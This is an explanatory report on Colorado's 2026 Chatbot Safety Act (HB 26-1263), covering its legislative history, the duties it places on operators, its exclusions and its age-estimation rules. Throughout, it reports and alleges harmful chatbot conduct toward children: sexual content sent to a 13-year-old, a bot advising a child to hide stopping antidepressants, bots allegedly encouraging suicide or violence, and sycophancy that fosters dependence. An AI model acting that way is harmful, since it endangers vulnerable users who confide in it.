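# Colorado's 2026 law on AI chatbots, children and suicide (House Bill 26-1263)

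## What the law is and why it was proposed

House Bill 26-1263 is a Colorado law on how companies must treat children who use their AI chatbots, and what a chatbot must do when a user of any age brings up suicide or self-harm. The legislature passed it in May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed it on 29 May, and companies must comply from 1 January 2027. The state's Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, calls it the Chatbot Safety Act.

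Under the law, a company that runs a chatbot is an "operator". The official summary of the signed act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), lists operators' duties. They must estimate their users' ages. When an operator knows that a user is under 18, it must tell the user that the chatbot is AI, and it may not give points or rewards to keep the child chatting. It must also take measures against sexual content and messages that simulate emotional dependence, and offer privacy and account settings that the child or a parent can manage.

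Some duties protect adults too. Operators must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and they may not present a chatbot's output as equivalent to the services of certain licensed professionals. They must also have a protocol for responding to messages about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It must include referring the user to a crisis service such as the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which anyone in the United States can call or text. Operators must report to the attorney general each year on this protocol and the number of crisis referrals they have made.

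The bill changed a good deal between February and May. For example, the version first filed, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), did not require operators to estimate users' ages. Its rules for minors applied only when an operator already knew, or was reasonably certain, that a user was a minor.

### Chatbots and companion chatbots

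A chatbot is a computer program that uses AI to hold a conversation with a user by text or voice. People use general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, for homework, recipes and computer code, and sometimes to talk about personal problems. A companion chatbot is one that a company designs, or a user adopts, for friendship, romance or emotional support. California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) explains that both states define them as systems that simulate an ongoing human-like relationship by asking the user for details and remembering them later.

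Colorado's act covers a broader category, the "conversational artificial intelligence service", which is an AI system open to the general public that mainly simulates human conversation. A list of exclusions narrows the definition.

Character.AI, the product at the centre of the Colorado cases, is at the companion end of the range. Its users chat with AI characters based on historical figures, cartoons and celebrities. According to CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025), a *60 Minutes* report, two former Google engineers founded the company after Google's executives judged their chatbot prototype not yet safe for public release. The app was rated safe for children aged 12 and up when it launched. By December 2025 it had more than 20 million monthly users, but that figure covers all ages and doesn't show how many teenagers used it for company or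 comfort.

A conversation with a chatbot can be riskier than a search. A search engine mostly returns links to pages that other people wrote for a general audience. A chatbot writes each message for one person and builds on what that person has already told it, so over weeks the conversation can drift to places no single question would have led. The chatbot may also raise subjects the user never asked about. Because its replies look like texts from a friend, a lonely child may confide in it as they would in a friend, but no person is there to notice and call a parent.

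Mitch Prinstein, who co-directs a centre on technology and brain development at the University of North Carolina, thinks flattery makes this worse. He told *60 Minutes* that chatbots are "sycophantic", meaning that they tend to agree with and validate the user, and that children badly want that kind of relationship. This is an expert's judgement and not a measurement, but the worry is understandable because a despairing teenager may need somebody to disagree.

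Two researchers from Parents Together, a family advocacy nonprofit, spent 50 hours chatting with Character.AI's characters while posing as children and teenagers. They logged more than 600 instances of harm, about one every five minutes. One "therapist" character advised a supposed 13-year-old to stop taking antidepressants and explained how to hide this from her mother. The rate deserves some caution because an advocacy group did the counting and its researchers wrote the child's side of every conversation. An ordinary child might encounter much less harm. Still, the test shows how the product responded to users who presented as children before the company tightened its rules in the autumn of 2025.

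### Juliana Peralta

The death most closely tied to the bill is that of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, who died by suicide in November 2023. Her parents say they carefully monitored her online life but had never heard of Character.AI. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, saw her typing and assumed she was texting friends. When police searched Juliana's phone after her death, they found the app open to a "romantic" conversation.

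The chat logs are the strongest evidence in the case. *60 Minutes* read more than 300 pages of Juliana's exchanges with one bot, Hero, which was based on a video game character. The early exchanges are about friend drama and difficult classes. Later she told the bot 55 times that she was feeling suicidal. Other characters sent her sexual material, and NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that the logs show she had not invited or started those conversations. Her mother says Juliana at first answered with phrases like "I'd like it if you stopped", then began looking up the terms and eventually replied in kind. Montoya estimates that between 10 and 20 bots were involved.

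We cannot tell from the logs why Juliana died. Montoya believes that much of the distress her daughter later took to another bot was shame over what had happened with the sexual chatbots. This is plausible, and Montoya knew her daughter and has read the transcripts. But we cannot learn from the transcripts what would have happened if Juliana had never opened the app, and her parents say she already had mild anxiety.

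The parents sued in September 2025. Their lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center list the defendants as Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The suit included Google because in 2024 it had paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring the founders back. The suit alleges that Character.AI *knowingly* designed and marketed chatbots that drew minors into sexualized conversations and manipulated them. The chat logs alone can't prove that the company knew, because they record only what the bots produced. A former Google employee told *60 Minutes* that the founders were aware their early technology was potentially dangerous. Character.AI replied that it had always prioritized safety, and Google said that Character.AI was a separate company that designed and managed its own models.

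A second Colorado suit, filed the same week, concerned an unnamed 13-year-old from Weld County. Both complaints allege that the chatbots cut the children off from friends and family and talked with them about sexually explicit subjects, according to The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025).

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several lawsuits brought by families. NPR confirms that Character.AI settled the suit over Juliana's death, so no judge or jury ruled on the allegation that its product caused her death. The logs are the part of the case that outsiders have been able to read.

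In October 2025, Character.AI said it would direct distressed users to help and stop letting under-18s hold back-and-forth conversations with its characters. Some weeks later, *60 Minutes* reporters tested the product and found it easy to lie about their age and reach the adult version. When they wrote that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared, but they could close it and keep chatting for as long as they liked. These were small tests by journalists, but they showed two problems that the Colorado law has to address: how a company finds out that a user is a child, and what should happen after the link appears.

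### The other cases

In February 2026, when the bill was new, The Colorado Sun (2026) connected it with another death in the state. The mother of a Colorado man who had killed himself was suing OpenAI, and her lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had acted as a "frighteningly effective suicide coach." No court had found this to be true when the Sun reported it. Because the man was an adult, the law's duties toward minors would not have protected him, but its suicide protocol applies to users of every age on any chatbot that the law covers.

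Two deaths in other states had already made the subject national news. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, and has said the bot encouraged him to kill himself. The family was among those that settled in January 2026. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, which, according to NPR, offered to help write his suicide note. His family's suit against OpenAI was still pending in September 2026.

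In a later case, the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google in March 2026 over his suicide the previous October. They allege that Gemini, with which he had developed a relationship, also encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google answered that AI models are not perfect and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. If Google is right about the referral, a user may still die even when a chatbot meets the central requirement of the suicide protocol, the Colorado law's main remedy.

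The number of lawsuits has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (October 2025) counted six by families of teenagers. NPR's review of legal records, published in September 2026, found at least 75 suits in federal and state courts against AI developers over alleged harms from chatbots, many of them involving children. Part of the rise may come from NPR's wider scope, which includes adults as well as teenagers. The number of suits also doesn't measure how often chatbots hurt people, because it depends on who finds the logs and a lawyer. States have begun to sue as well. Kentucky's attorney general brought the first state case against Character.AI in January 2026, relying on existing privacy and consumer protection law.

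### What the sponsors said

Representatives Sean Camacho and Javier Mabrey and Senator Iman Jodeh, all Democrats, sponsored the bill with Senator John Carson, a Republican. Camacho, who led the effort in the House, told The Colorado Sun that the idea came from constituents, some of whom had reported that chatbots "sexually groomed" their children, who then harmed themselves. He said the only topic that came up more often between legislative sessions was the Taxpayer's Bill of Rights, Colorado's constitutional limit on taxes and state revenue. He also said the sponsors had worked with technology companies to find rules the companies could reasonably carry out, and had borrowed parts of other states' laws.

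Camacho gave a more personal reason in *Bipartisan Legislation Introduced to Protect Coloradans in the Age of AI Adoption* (2026), a press release from Healthier Colorado, the advocacy group that led the push for the bill. He wrote that, as a parent, he worried every day about what unchecked AI would mean for his children. After the signing, he said in a statement quoted in the Miami Herald's *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids* that chatbots "have encouraged suicide attempts and engaged in romantic interactions with minors."

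Juliana's logs and the Parents Together test strongly support the second half of that sentence. The first half depends more on what families allege in court. Juliana's own parents, however, complained that the bots failed to respond adequately when she asked for help. The difference matters in practice because preventing a chatbot from encouraging suicide and getting it to respond well to a suicidal child are separate engineering problems.

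Mabrey argued that large technology companies stand to profit from turning everyday conversation with AI into a game, which partly explains why a suicide-prevention bill also bans reward points for children. Jodeh said she wanted children to turn to trusted adults in times of need. In Carson's view, the evidence already showed harm, and protecting young people was not a partisan issue.

Juliana's mother, Montoya, had gone to Colorado lawmakers hoping to help design a law, but she called on Polis to veto the one they passed. She objected that it requires only "technically feasible" measures, which in her view leaves too much to the companies. *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 she was campaigning with other parents for a stronger version. Healthier Colorado defends the act as the strongest in the country but says it too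 had pushed for more than the governor signed.

### Dates

- **19 February 2026:** the sponsors introduce the bill in the House.
- **12 May 2026:** the House accepts the Senate's changes and passes the final text.
- **29 May 2026:** Governor Polis signs the act.
- **12 August 2026:** the act formally takes effect, after the 90 days that Colorado allows for a referendum petition.
- **1 January 2027:** the duties on operators begin.
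- **1 July 2027:** annual reporting to the attorney general begins.

The last three dates appear in the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263 Fiscal Note* (2026), the legislature's nonpartisan analysis of the enacted bill. The legislature's record and the formal statement that the attorney general's department issued with its draft rules in August both give the signing date as 29 May 2026. The Colorado Attorney General's official page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, gives it as 1 July 2026.

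## Which chatbots and companies are covered

The duties in the act depend on how it defines a "conversational artificial intelligence service" and its "operator". A company has no duties under the act for software that falls outside the service definition. Fox and Shah (2026) therefore have good reason to treat the exclusions as central to the law in *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*, an analysis for the legal news service Law360.

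The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), filed on 11 August, is the best guide to how the state would apply the definitions. The Colorado Attorney General planned to circulate a revision by 23 September and hold a hearing on 26 October, so the final rules may differ.

### What counts as a service

The act defines a service as an AI system that is "accessible to the general public" and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" through "adaptive" text, images or sound, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary.

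The public-access requirement is the easiest to apply. Under the draft rules, a chatbot meets it if consumers can access it directly, whether for free, by signing up or by paying for a subscription. A system open only to a company's employees does not meet it. The definition has no minimum number of users, so a hobby project with a hundred users could count.

"Primarily simulates" is harder to interpret, and the draft rules don't define it. Read broadly, the phrase describes how a system communicates, and covers one that takes a message and answers as a person would. OpenAI could argue for a narrower reading, in which ChatGPT primarily writes code, solves equations and summarizes documents, and conversation is only how people ask for these things. The broad reading fits the rest of the text better, because under the narrow one few business and shopping assistants would have met the definition,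 and the legislature would hardly have needed to exclude them. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, also take the broad view. They count Colorado among five states whose laws reach any bot that simulates human conversation, while most of the others reach only humanlike bots that sustain a relationship.

The House added the word "adaptive", also without defining it. Presumably it means that the replies change with what the user writes, which would exclude a phone menu that plays recordings. A company might argue that "adaptive" means learning about a user over time, and that the act therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that doesn't remember past conversations. That argument seems weak, since such a chatbot still adapts each reply to the current conversation.

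### Who counts as an operator

The introduced bill, dated 19 February, defined an operator as a person that "develops and makes publicly available" a service. Many companion apps run on a language model that the app's owner rents from a larger company. Because the definition required an operator to do both, such an owner could have argued that it wasn't covered, since it hadn't developed anything.

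The House replaced this definition on 20 April. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* L.008, which Representative Camacho moved, applied to any "partnership, corporation, or entity" that makes a service publicly available or "controls access to" it. That wording dealt with the rented model, but it arguably also covered a school or library that hands out log-ins. The amendment also dropped the word "person", so it might not have covered a lone programmer who put a chatbot online.

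The Senate's business, labor and technology committee adopted the present wording on 5 May in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* L.019. An operator is now a person, partnership, corporation or entity that either develops a service and makes it publicly available, or offers one to a consumer. The official summary of the act contains the same two alternatives. The owner of a companion app is therefore an operator if it offers the app to consumers, even if someone else built the underlying model.

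The law's effect on the company that built the model is less certain. The introduced bill had a clause protecting a developer from liability when a separate operator turned its AI system into a chatbot, but the House version, the text as amended on 20 April, omits it. The developer must now rely on the exclusion for software "primarily designed and marketed for use by a developer or researcher". That exclusion probably covers OpenAI when it sells programmers access to a bare model. It is less likely to cover a company that licenses a finished chatbot to another business, because the draft rules treat licensing to a third party as making the service publicly available. Both companies could then be operators of the same chatbot. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (2026), a letter from the business federation, had asked for guidance on "publicly available" a month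 earlier, calling it central to the scope of the act.

App stores and search engines have a separate exception, which was in the introduced bill and which L.019 did not change. A store or search engine is not an operator "solely because" it provides access to somebody else's chatbot. The exception wouldn't exempt Google as the operator of Gemini, which is Google's own product.

The definition of an operator is not limited to businesses. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff expect the state's Office of Information Technology to update its policies and advise agencies on the AI services they use, though few agency platforms include such services.

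### The twelve exclusions

The introduced bill had six exclusions. The House removed one and added six, which made eleven, and L.019 added a twelfth.

| Number | Software outside the definition | History up to L.019 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Tools mainly for developers or researchers | In the introduced bill |
| II | Shopping, payments and customer service | New in the House version |
| III | Tools for a "narrow and discrete topic" | In the introduced bill; the House added conditions on sexual content and suicide |
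| IV | Tools mainly for commercial use by businesses | In the introduced bill; the House added a list of business purposes |
| V | Voice or text assistants for consumer devices | Voice only in the introduced bill; the House added text and conditions; L.019 loosened one |
| VI | Tools a business uses solely internally | In the introduced bill |
| VII | Video game features | New in the House version |
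| VIII | Theme park and similar attractions | New in the House version |
| IX | Tools that health-care bodies and their contractors use under federal privacy law | New in the House version |
| X | Tools that entities under Colorado's Health Care Availability Act use | New in the House version |
| XI | School tools | New in the House version; L.019 loosened it |
| XII | Features inside other software | Broad in the introduced bill; absent from the House version; L.019 restored it with limits |

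The department's draft rules use these same numbers for exclusions III, IV, VII, XI and XII of the signed act, so the Senate's last amendments, on 8 May, do not seem to have changed the order of the list.

For business tools, the department would look at whether any consumer can use the interface, whether the company markets mainly to businesses, and whether the design serves a business function such as training or technical assistance. The act can therefore cover a consumer app but not an office product built on the same model.

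The shopping exclusion is unusually broad. In the text the Colorado General Assembly published after the House floor debate, it covers software "primarily designed" for commerce, including product recommendations and customer support. It has no condition about sexual content or suicide, and the draft rules contain no test for the exclusion.

The exclusion for single-topic tools was just as open in the introduced bill, but L.008 restricted it to tools that "cannot" generate sexually explicit outputs or maintain dialogue about suicide or self-harm. *Pre-Rulemaking for the Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a letter from the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), describes a further limit in the enacted text, on dialogue about harm to others. FPF mainly complained that "narrow and discrete topic" was undefined. It wrote that a billing bot clearly qualifies for the exclusion and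 an open-ended wellness assistant likely doesn't, but that tutoring tools and workplace assistants are hard cases because they may start with a narrow purpose and then remember the user and talk about other things.

The department's draft, filed four weeks after FPF's letter, is fairly strict. The department would consider whether the output came from a "bounded task", such as answering a billing question or scheduling an appointment. It accepts menu-based and rule-based chatbots if they can't produce the prohibited outputs. But a company whose bot answers billing questions could instead claim the customer-service exclusion, which has no conditions.

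"Cannot" may be the most demanding word in the list. A language model writes each reply anew, and its maker can make sexual output rare but is unable to guarantee that it never occurs. Elsewhere the act allows for this by requiring only "technically feasible" measures against such output. Read literally, "cannot" would limit the single-topic exclusion to scripted bots and a few tightly constrained models. Companies will presumably argue that a well-filtered chatbot "cannot" do these things in any practical sense.

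The bill as introduced exempted every voice-activated assistant for a consumer device. *House Floor Amendment* L.005 extended the exemption to assistants that users activate by text, but only if they cannot generate sexually explicit outputs or "maintain dialogue related to suicidal ideation or self-harm". L.019 then changed "maintain" to "encourage", but only in this exemption.

If a teenager tells a smart speaker that she wants to die, and it gives her the 988 number and keeps answering as she talks, it has maintained a dialogue about suicide. Its maker would lose the exclusion under the House version but would probably keep it under L.019, because the speaker did not encourage the dialogue. A sensible argument for the change is that "maintain" gave companies a reason to make their devices go silent at the first mention of suicide. But the change also means that an assistant could hold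 a long conversation about suicide with a child while its maker had no duty to write a protocol for it. The draft rules don't quote this exclusion, and four Senate floor amendments followed L.019, so a company that plans to rely on "encourage" should confirm that the word is in the signed text.

The law excludes chatbots in video games only if their conversation is limited to the game. Under the draft rules, they could discuss the gameplay, story or functions. Another factor would be whether the chatbot is the primary or only component of the game, which would make it hard to relabel a companion app as a game. Chatbots at theme parks and other location-based attractions get a similar exclusion if they talk only about the attraction.

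The health-care exclusions depend on who uses the software. One applies to hospitals, insurers and others that the federal health privacy law covers, along with their contractors. The other applies to entities subject to the Health Care Availability Act, Colorado's law on malpractice claims. This second exclusion is loosely worded. The House version excludes any software that "is used by" such an entity, which could be read to exempt ChatGPT because hospital staff can use it. A court would almost certainly reject that reading, because it would leave the act with little effect.

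School tools must support "specific and limited" purposes, such as instruction, accessibility or student support, and must not be designed to simulate companionship or encourage emotional dependence. The House version applied only to "narrowly tailored" tools. Amendment L.019 removed that phrase but kept "specific and limited", so the practical difference may be small.

### Features inside other software

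The exclusion for features inside other software matters most to large technology companies. The introduced bill exempted any feature within another program "that is not a conversational artificial intelligence service". The natural reading is that the host program must not itself be a chatbot. On that reading, a chatbot inside Gmail or Instagram would have been exempt from every duty, because neither program is a chatbot. Even a companion character might have been exempt if its owner had put it inside a photo app.

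By 20 April the bill no longer contained this exclusion. Amendment L.019 restored it, but only for features "not designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotionally dependent interaction", and only outside social media platforms. The department's draft rules confirm that the signed act contains the exclusion and both companionship tests, but they don't discuss the social media limit.

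To decide whether a company designed a chatbot for companionship, the department would consider whether the chatbot has humanlike features, such as a name, an avatar or a backstory, whether it remembers past conversations, and whether the company promoted or failed to address sycophancy. Ordinary assistants now have names and memories too, so these factors apply well beyond romantic chatbots. The department would weigh the factors together, so a memory feature alone might not decide the question.

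The law's test for emotional dependence includes whether the operator checks its safeguards, whether they still work after a model update, and whether the operator promptly fixes weaknesses. A feature could therefore qualify for the exclusion at launch and lose it a year later because the operator had stopped testing.

L.019 also kept the old phrase "that is not a conversational artificial intelligence service", in which "that" could refer to either the host program or the feature inside it. If it refers to the host program, a chatbot inside Gmail can qualify for the exclusion. If it refers to the feature, the exclusion has no effect, because it exempts only features that never met the definition. Courts usually avoid a reading that makes a provision pointless, which favours the companies. However, the department applies the companionship test, which is in the same sentence, to the chatbot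 and not to its host, so a lawyer who wanted to bring the Gmail chatbot under the act could argue that the whole sentence is about the chatbot.

### How the definitions apply to well-known products

Character.AI is the clearest example of a covered chatbot because it is open to the public, conversation is the whole product, and none of the exclusions fits. The bot that Juliana Peralta confided in was based on a video game character but was not a feature of a video game, so the game exclusion wouldn't apply to a similar bot today.

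ChatGPT's consumer app is almost as clearly covered. OpenAI's best argument against coverage would be the one about "primarily simulates", but it is not strong. The act probably doesn't cover the version that companies buy for their staff.

The Gemini app is in the same position as ChatGPT, except that Gemini is also the built-in assistant on many Android phones. Because a phone is a consumer electronic device, Google could claim the voice-assistant exclusion for Gemini in that role, but it would have to show that Gemini "cannot" generate sexually explicit outputs.

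Gemini can draft replies and summarize long threads inside Gmail. If it did only that, the exclusion for features would very likely apply, because these tools are not designed for companionship and Gmail is not a social network in the ordinary sense. But Gmail also has a side panel where the user can chat with Gemini about anything, and lawyers could disagree about whether the exclusion covers it. Google would call the panel a feature of Gmail, while a regulator could argue that it is the Gemini service itself, made available inside Gmail.

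Meta AI inside Instagram is an easier case because it converses with the public and, under amendment L.019, the feature exclusion does not apply to any feature of a social media platform. The amendment uses the definition of a social media platform from another part of the state's consumer protection law, so the harder cases will be chatbots inside messaging apps and online games, whose owners may argue that they don't run social media.

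A smart speaker that sets timers and plays music is outside the act. The word "cannot" is as hard to apply to a newer speaker that runs on a language model and chats freely as it is to Gemini on a phone.

Whether the act covers a game character depends on whether the character will maintain dialogue unrelated to the game. A blacksmith who discusses only swords and quests is outside the act, but if he will also talk about the player's parents' divorce, the studio becomes an operator.

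A maths tutor chatbot that a school district provides to its pupils probably qualifies as a school tool, unless its maker designed it to act like a devoted friend. It is less clear whether the same tutor qualifies on a parent's tablet, because the exclusion requires "a school setting" and nobody has yet defined that term. Using it for homework at home might count if the school assigned the tool. If the parent bought it privately, the company may have to rely on a different exclusion by arguing that mathematics is a narrow and discrete topic, and meet that exclusion's conditions.

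### The dispute over the exclusions

The Miami Herald reported that some advocates of tight regulation thought the final bill did not go far enough. Montoya objected to the words "technically feasible", but critics like her could also object to the exclusions. A child in distress may confide in any chatbot within reach, including one on a bedroom speaker or a school laptop. If an exclusion applies, the child loses all of the law's protections, including the crisis referral.

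Many of the exclusions also depend much more on what the company designed the software to do than on how people use it. Colorado may be more lenient here than California's 2025 bill. *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell, warned that a customer-service bot could lose its exclusion from the California bill if its use extended to supporting users' social and emotional needs. In Colorado, a shopping assistant that lonely teenagers treat as a friend could still be "primarily designed" for shopping.

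The main arguments for excluding low-risk tools are cost and privacy. Without exclusions, a courier company would have to gather evidence about the age of everyone who asked its chatbot about a late parcel, and file a yearly report on its suicide protocol. FPF wants clear examples that keep the act focused on open-ended companions and leave out tools that don't raise the same concerns about children. Nearly all the state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared have some exception for business or narrow-purpose chatbots.

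This argument is convincing for the parcel bot but much weaker for a school chatbot that offers "student support", because a pupil might well mention self-harm to it. The single-topic exclusion is a better model because it doesn't cover tools that can hold a conversation about suicide. The legislature could have put the same condition on school tools, or exempted them from age estimation while keeping the duty to refer a suicidal pupil to a crisis line.

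## How a company must work out that a user is a child

The operator must estimate its users' ages, and the act's special protections for minors apply once it knows that a user is under 18. The suicide protocol does not depend on the operator estimating or knowing a user's age, so a 15-year-old whom the operator mistakes for an adult should still get a crisis referral.

For the first step, an operator can use either "commercially reasonable methods" or "generally accepted methods" and needs only to estimate a user's age, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the act. The summary specifies no technology or minimum accuracy. An estimate is a reasoned judgement that somebody is probably 15 or probably 40, whereas verification means checking the age against evidence such as a driving licence. A company can therefore meet the first step's requirements and still be wrong about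 many users' ages.

### How the wording changed

| Version | Duty to find out ages | When the duties toward minors begin |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced bill, 19 February | None | The operator "knows or has reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor |
| House version, 20 April | "Estimate or obtain" ages | The same |
| The act, signed 29 May | "Estimate" ages | The operator "knows"; the state's draft rules also cover wilful disregard of strong evidence |

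The introduced text of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) gave companies a reason not to ask users' ages. A company whose app never requested a birthday would rarely be certain of anyone's age, and so would rarely have any duties to minors under the bill. The House version, published after the floor debate, closed that gap by requiring operators to "estimate or obtain" ages.

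The Senate then dropped "obtain". The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), a fiscal note dated 4 May, still has both verbs, but the staff's final note, issued in July, has only "estimate". The change may have made the law stricter, because "obtain" might have let a company ask for a birthday and do nothing more. Or it may have made the law less intrusive, because "obtain" might have encouraged companies to collect identity documents. The practical difference is probably small, because the state's draft rules accept documents as one option among several and reject a birthday alone.

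The law's summary says only that the duties begin when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor. But the formal statement accompanying the draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), explains how the department would decide whether an operator "willfully disregarded clear and convincing information" about a minor's age. The older phrase, "reasonable certainty", appears in neither the summary nor the draft rule on age. The best reading is that an operator is responsible both when it knows a user is a minor and when it deliberately ignores strong evidence of this.

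In American courts, "clear and convincing" evidence is stronger than evidence that makes something more likely than not, but weaker than proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the phrase means the same in the Colorado law, a company whose software gives a 60% chance that a user is a minor could argue that it has no clear and convincing evidence to disregard.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft rules would make that argument harder to sustain. They list several signs of wilful disregard, including ignoring an estimate that a user is under 18, ignoring a parent's complaint, and offering a birthday form that fills in an adult date by default. Another sign is failing to act on what users write, such as a plain statement that they are under 18 or repeated talk about high school. Under the draft, a company would find it hard to defend treating a user as an adult after seeing months of messages like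 Juliana Peralta's early ones about her classes.

Under the draft, a company also can't use an inconclusive result about a user's age as the basis for deciding that the user is an adult. This rule doesn't quite require the company to treat the user as a child, and neither does the rest of the draft, but a cautious company will do so anyway.

### How the methods work

The oldest method is to ask users for a birthday or have them tick a box, and to accept the answer. This costs almost nothing and collects little data, but a child can get past it by lying. The draft rules don't let an operator rely solely on a user's own declaration, or on terms of service that restrict who may use the product. A company that bans minors therefore still has to estimate users' ages to enforce the ban.

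Age prediction estimates a user's age from their behaviour. A company trains a statistical model on accounts whose owners' ages it believes it knows, and the model learns how vocabulary, subjects, hours of use and the age of the account vary with the owner's age. For each new user, the model estimates the probability that they are a minor, and the company gives the restricted version to everyone above a cutoff it has chosen. The method needs no documents, and the estimate can improve as the user keeps chatting. It is least accurate in the first few minutes, when there is little data, and it can mistake an adult who teaches at a high school or writes like a teenager for a minor.

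Facial estimation uses software trained on faces of known age to estimate a person's age from a selfie or short video, without necessarily identifying the person. But 17-year-olds and 19-year-olds look much alike. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs in 2024, the most accurate was off by an average of 3.1 years on a set of visa photographs. Newer software may do better, but a company that wants to detect nearly all 17-year-olds still has to set its threshold well above 18 and ask many people in their early twenties for further proof.

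Identity checks are the most direct method. The user photographs a government document and takes a live picture, and software compares the two faces. This catches most people using a borrowed document, but a teenager may still pass with an older sibling's help. It also shuts out adults who have no suitable document, and it can attach a legal name to very private conversations.

A newer technique, the zero-knowledge proof, avoids part of this problem. A trusted body checks the person's age once and issues a digital credential. The person's device can then use the credential to prove mathematically to the chatbot company that the person is over 18, without revealing a name or birthday. The draft lists this as a generally accepted method, along with identity checks that use facial matching, analysis of the online history behind a verified email address, and any method that meets ISO/IEC 27566,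 an international standard for age checks.

In July, FPF asked the department for flexible, interoperable age-estimation rules. The draft gives companies a good deal of flexibility, because the department would consider an operator's size and resources and the cost and effectiveness of the available techniques. It might therefore accept a cheaper method from a two-person start-up than from Google.

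Whatever method the operator uses, it would have to test it, produce measurable results, look for fraud and revise its estimates as new evidence arrives. The draft would require accuracy "in line with industry standard rates" but gives no figure. If companies typically miss a fifth of minors, one that also misses a fifth could claim to comply.

The rules would take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the law's duties. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the October hearing objected to the short time left to implement the rules. The complaint has some merit for age checks, because a company can't properly test a prediction model in a few weeks.

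### What the large companies do

The largest companies had begun to estimate users' ages before Colorado required it. OpenAI started rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system uses information such as how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active and what age the owner gave. Users it classifies as under 18 get a more restricted version of ChatGPT. Adults who are wrongly classified can remove the restrictions by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

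Google began estimating the ages of its American account holders in 2025, partly from their searches and the YouTube videos they watched. It already has years of these records for many people, so it can estimate age more easily than a new companion app that has only a sign-up form. Adults whom Google mistakes for minors can correct the error with a document or a selfie.

Character.AI and Meta have gone further and closed products to minors. Character.AI said it would enforce its October 2025 ban with its own prediction model and outside tools, including Persona's. The *60 Minutes* reporters got around the ban by lying about their age. Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, but not to its general assistant. The suspension also covered people who had given an adult birthday but whom Meta's software identified as likely teenagers.

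Banning minors is in one way the simplest response to the Colorado law, since a company that keeps every minor out has none to protect. But a ban also makes each mistake about a user's age more serious, because a 15-year-old who gets past it is using a product designed only for adults.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users who are minors and 90,000 who are adults, and the age-prediction system misses 10% of the minors and wrongly flags 10% of the adults as minors. These rates are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements of any company's product.

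The system misses 1,000 minors (10,000 × 0.10) and correctly restricts the other 9,000. It also puts 9,000 adults into the restricted version (90,000 × 0.10). So half of the people in that version are adults, even though the system is right about 90% of users in both groups. This happens because there are nine adults for every minor, so 10% of the adults is as many people as 90% of the minors.

The company can't reduce both errors by moving its cutoff. The table shows what might happen with a stricter cutoff, with a looser one, and with the original error rates on a service that has fewer minors.

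| Case | Minors missed | Adults wrongly restricted | Adults as a share of everyone restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% minors; misses 10% of minors, flags 10% of adults | 1,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| Stricter cutoff: misses 3%, flags 25% | 300 | 22,500 | 70% |
| Looser cutoff: misses 30%, flags 2% | 3,000 | 1,800 | 20% |
| 2% minors; misses 10%, flags 10% | 200 | 9,800 | 84% |

The harm from a wrong restriction depends on what happens next. If 80% of the 9,000 misjudged adults in the first case send in a selfie or a document to leave the children's version, 7,200 will have handed over sensitive data and 1,800 will remain restricted. Some minors will try the same route. If 5% of the 9,000 correctly flagged minors succeed, the number of minors missed rises by 450, from 1,000 to 1,450.

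Companies will be tempted to choose the looser cutoff, because adults mistaken for minors complain and cancel subscriptions, while a teenager with adult access has no reason to report the error. The act sets no cutoff, so a company's choice can determine whether it "knows" about 7,000 of these minors or 9,700. This seems to me the largest gap in the two-step rule. The draft rules would help most if the final version required companies to publish how often they mistake adults for minors and minors for adults.

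### Age signals from phones and app stores

A second Colorado law may take over some of this work. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-051* (2026) requires the companies behind operating systems, such as Apple and Google, to collect a user's age or age range when somebody sets up a device, and to pass the range on to apps. The Colorado General Assembly's *Age Attestation on Computing Devices* (2026) records that Governor Polis signed the bill on 3 June 2026, while Colorado Politics' *Colorado will soon require age-bracket verification for online platforms* (2026) gives the date as 4 June.

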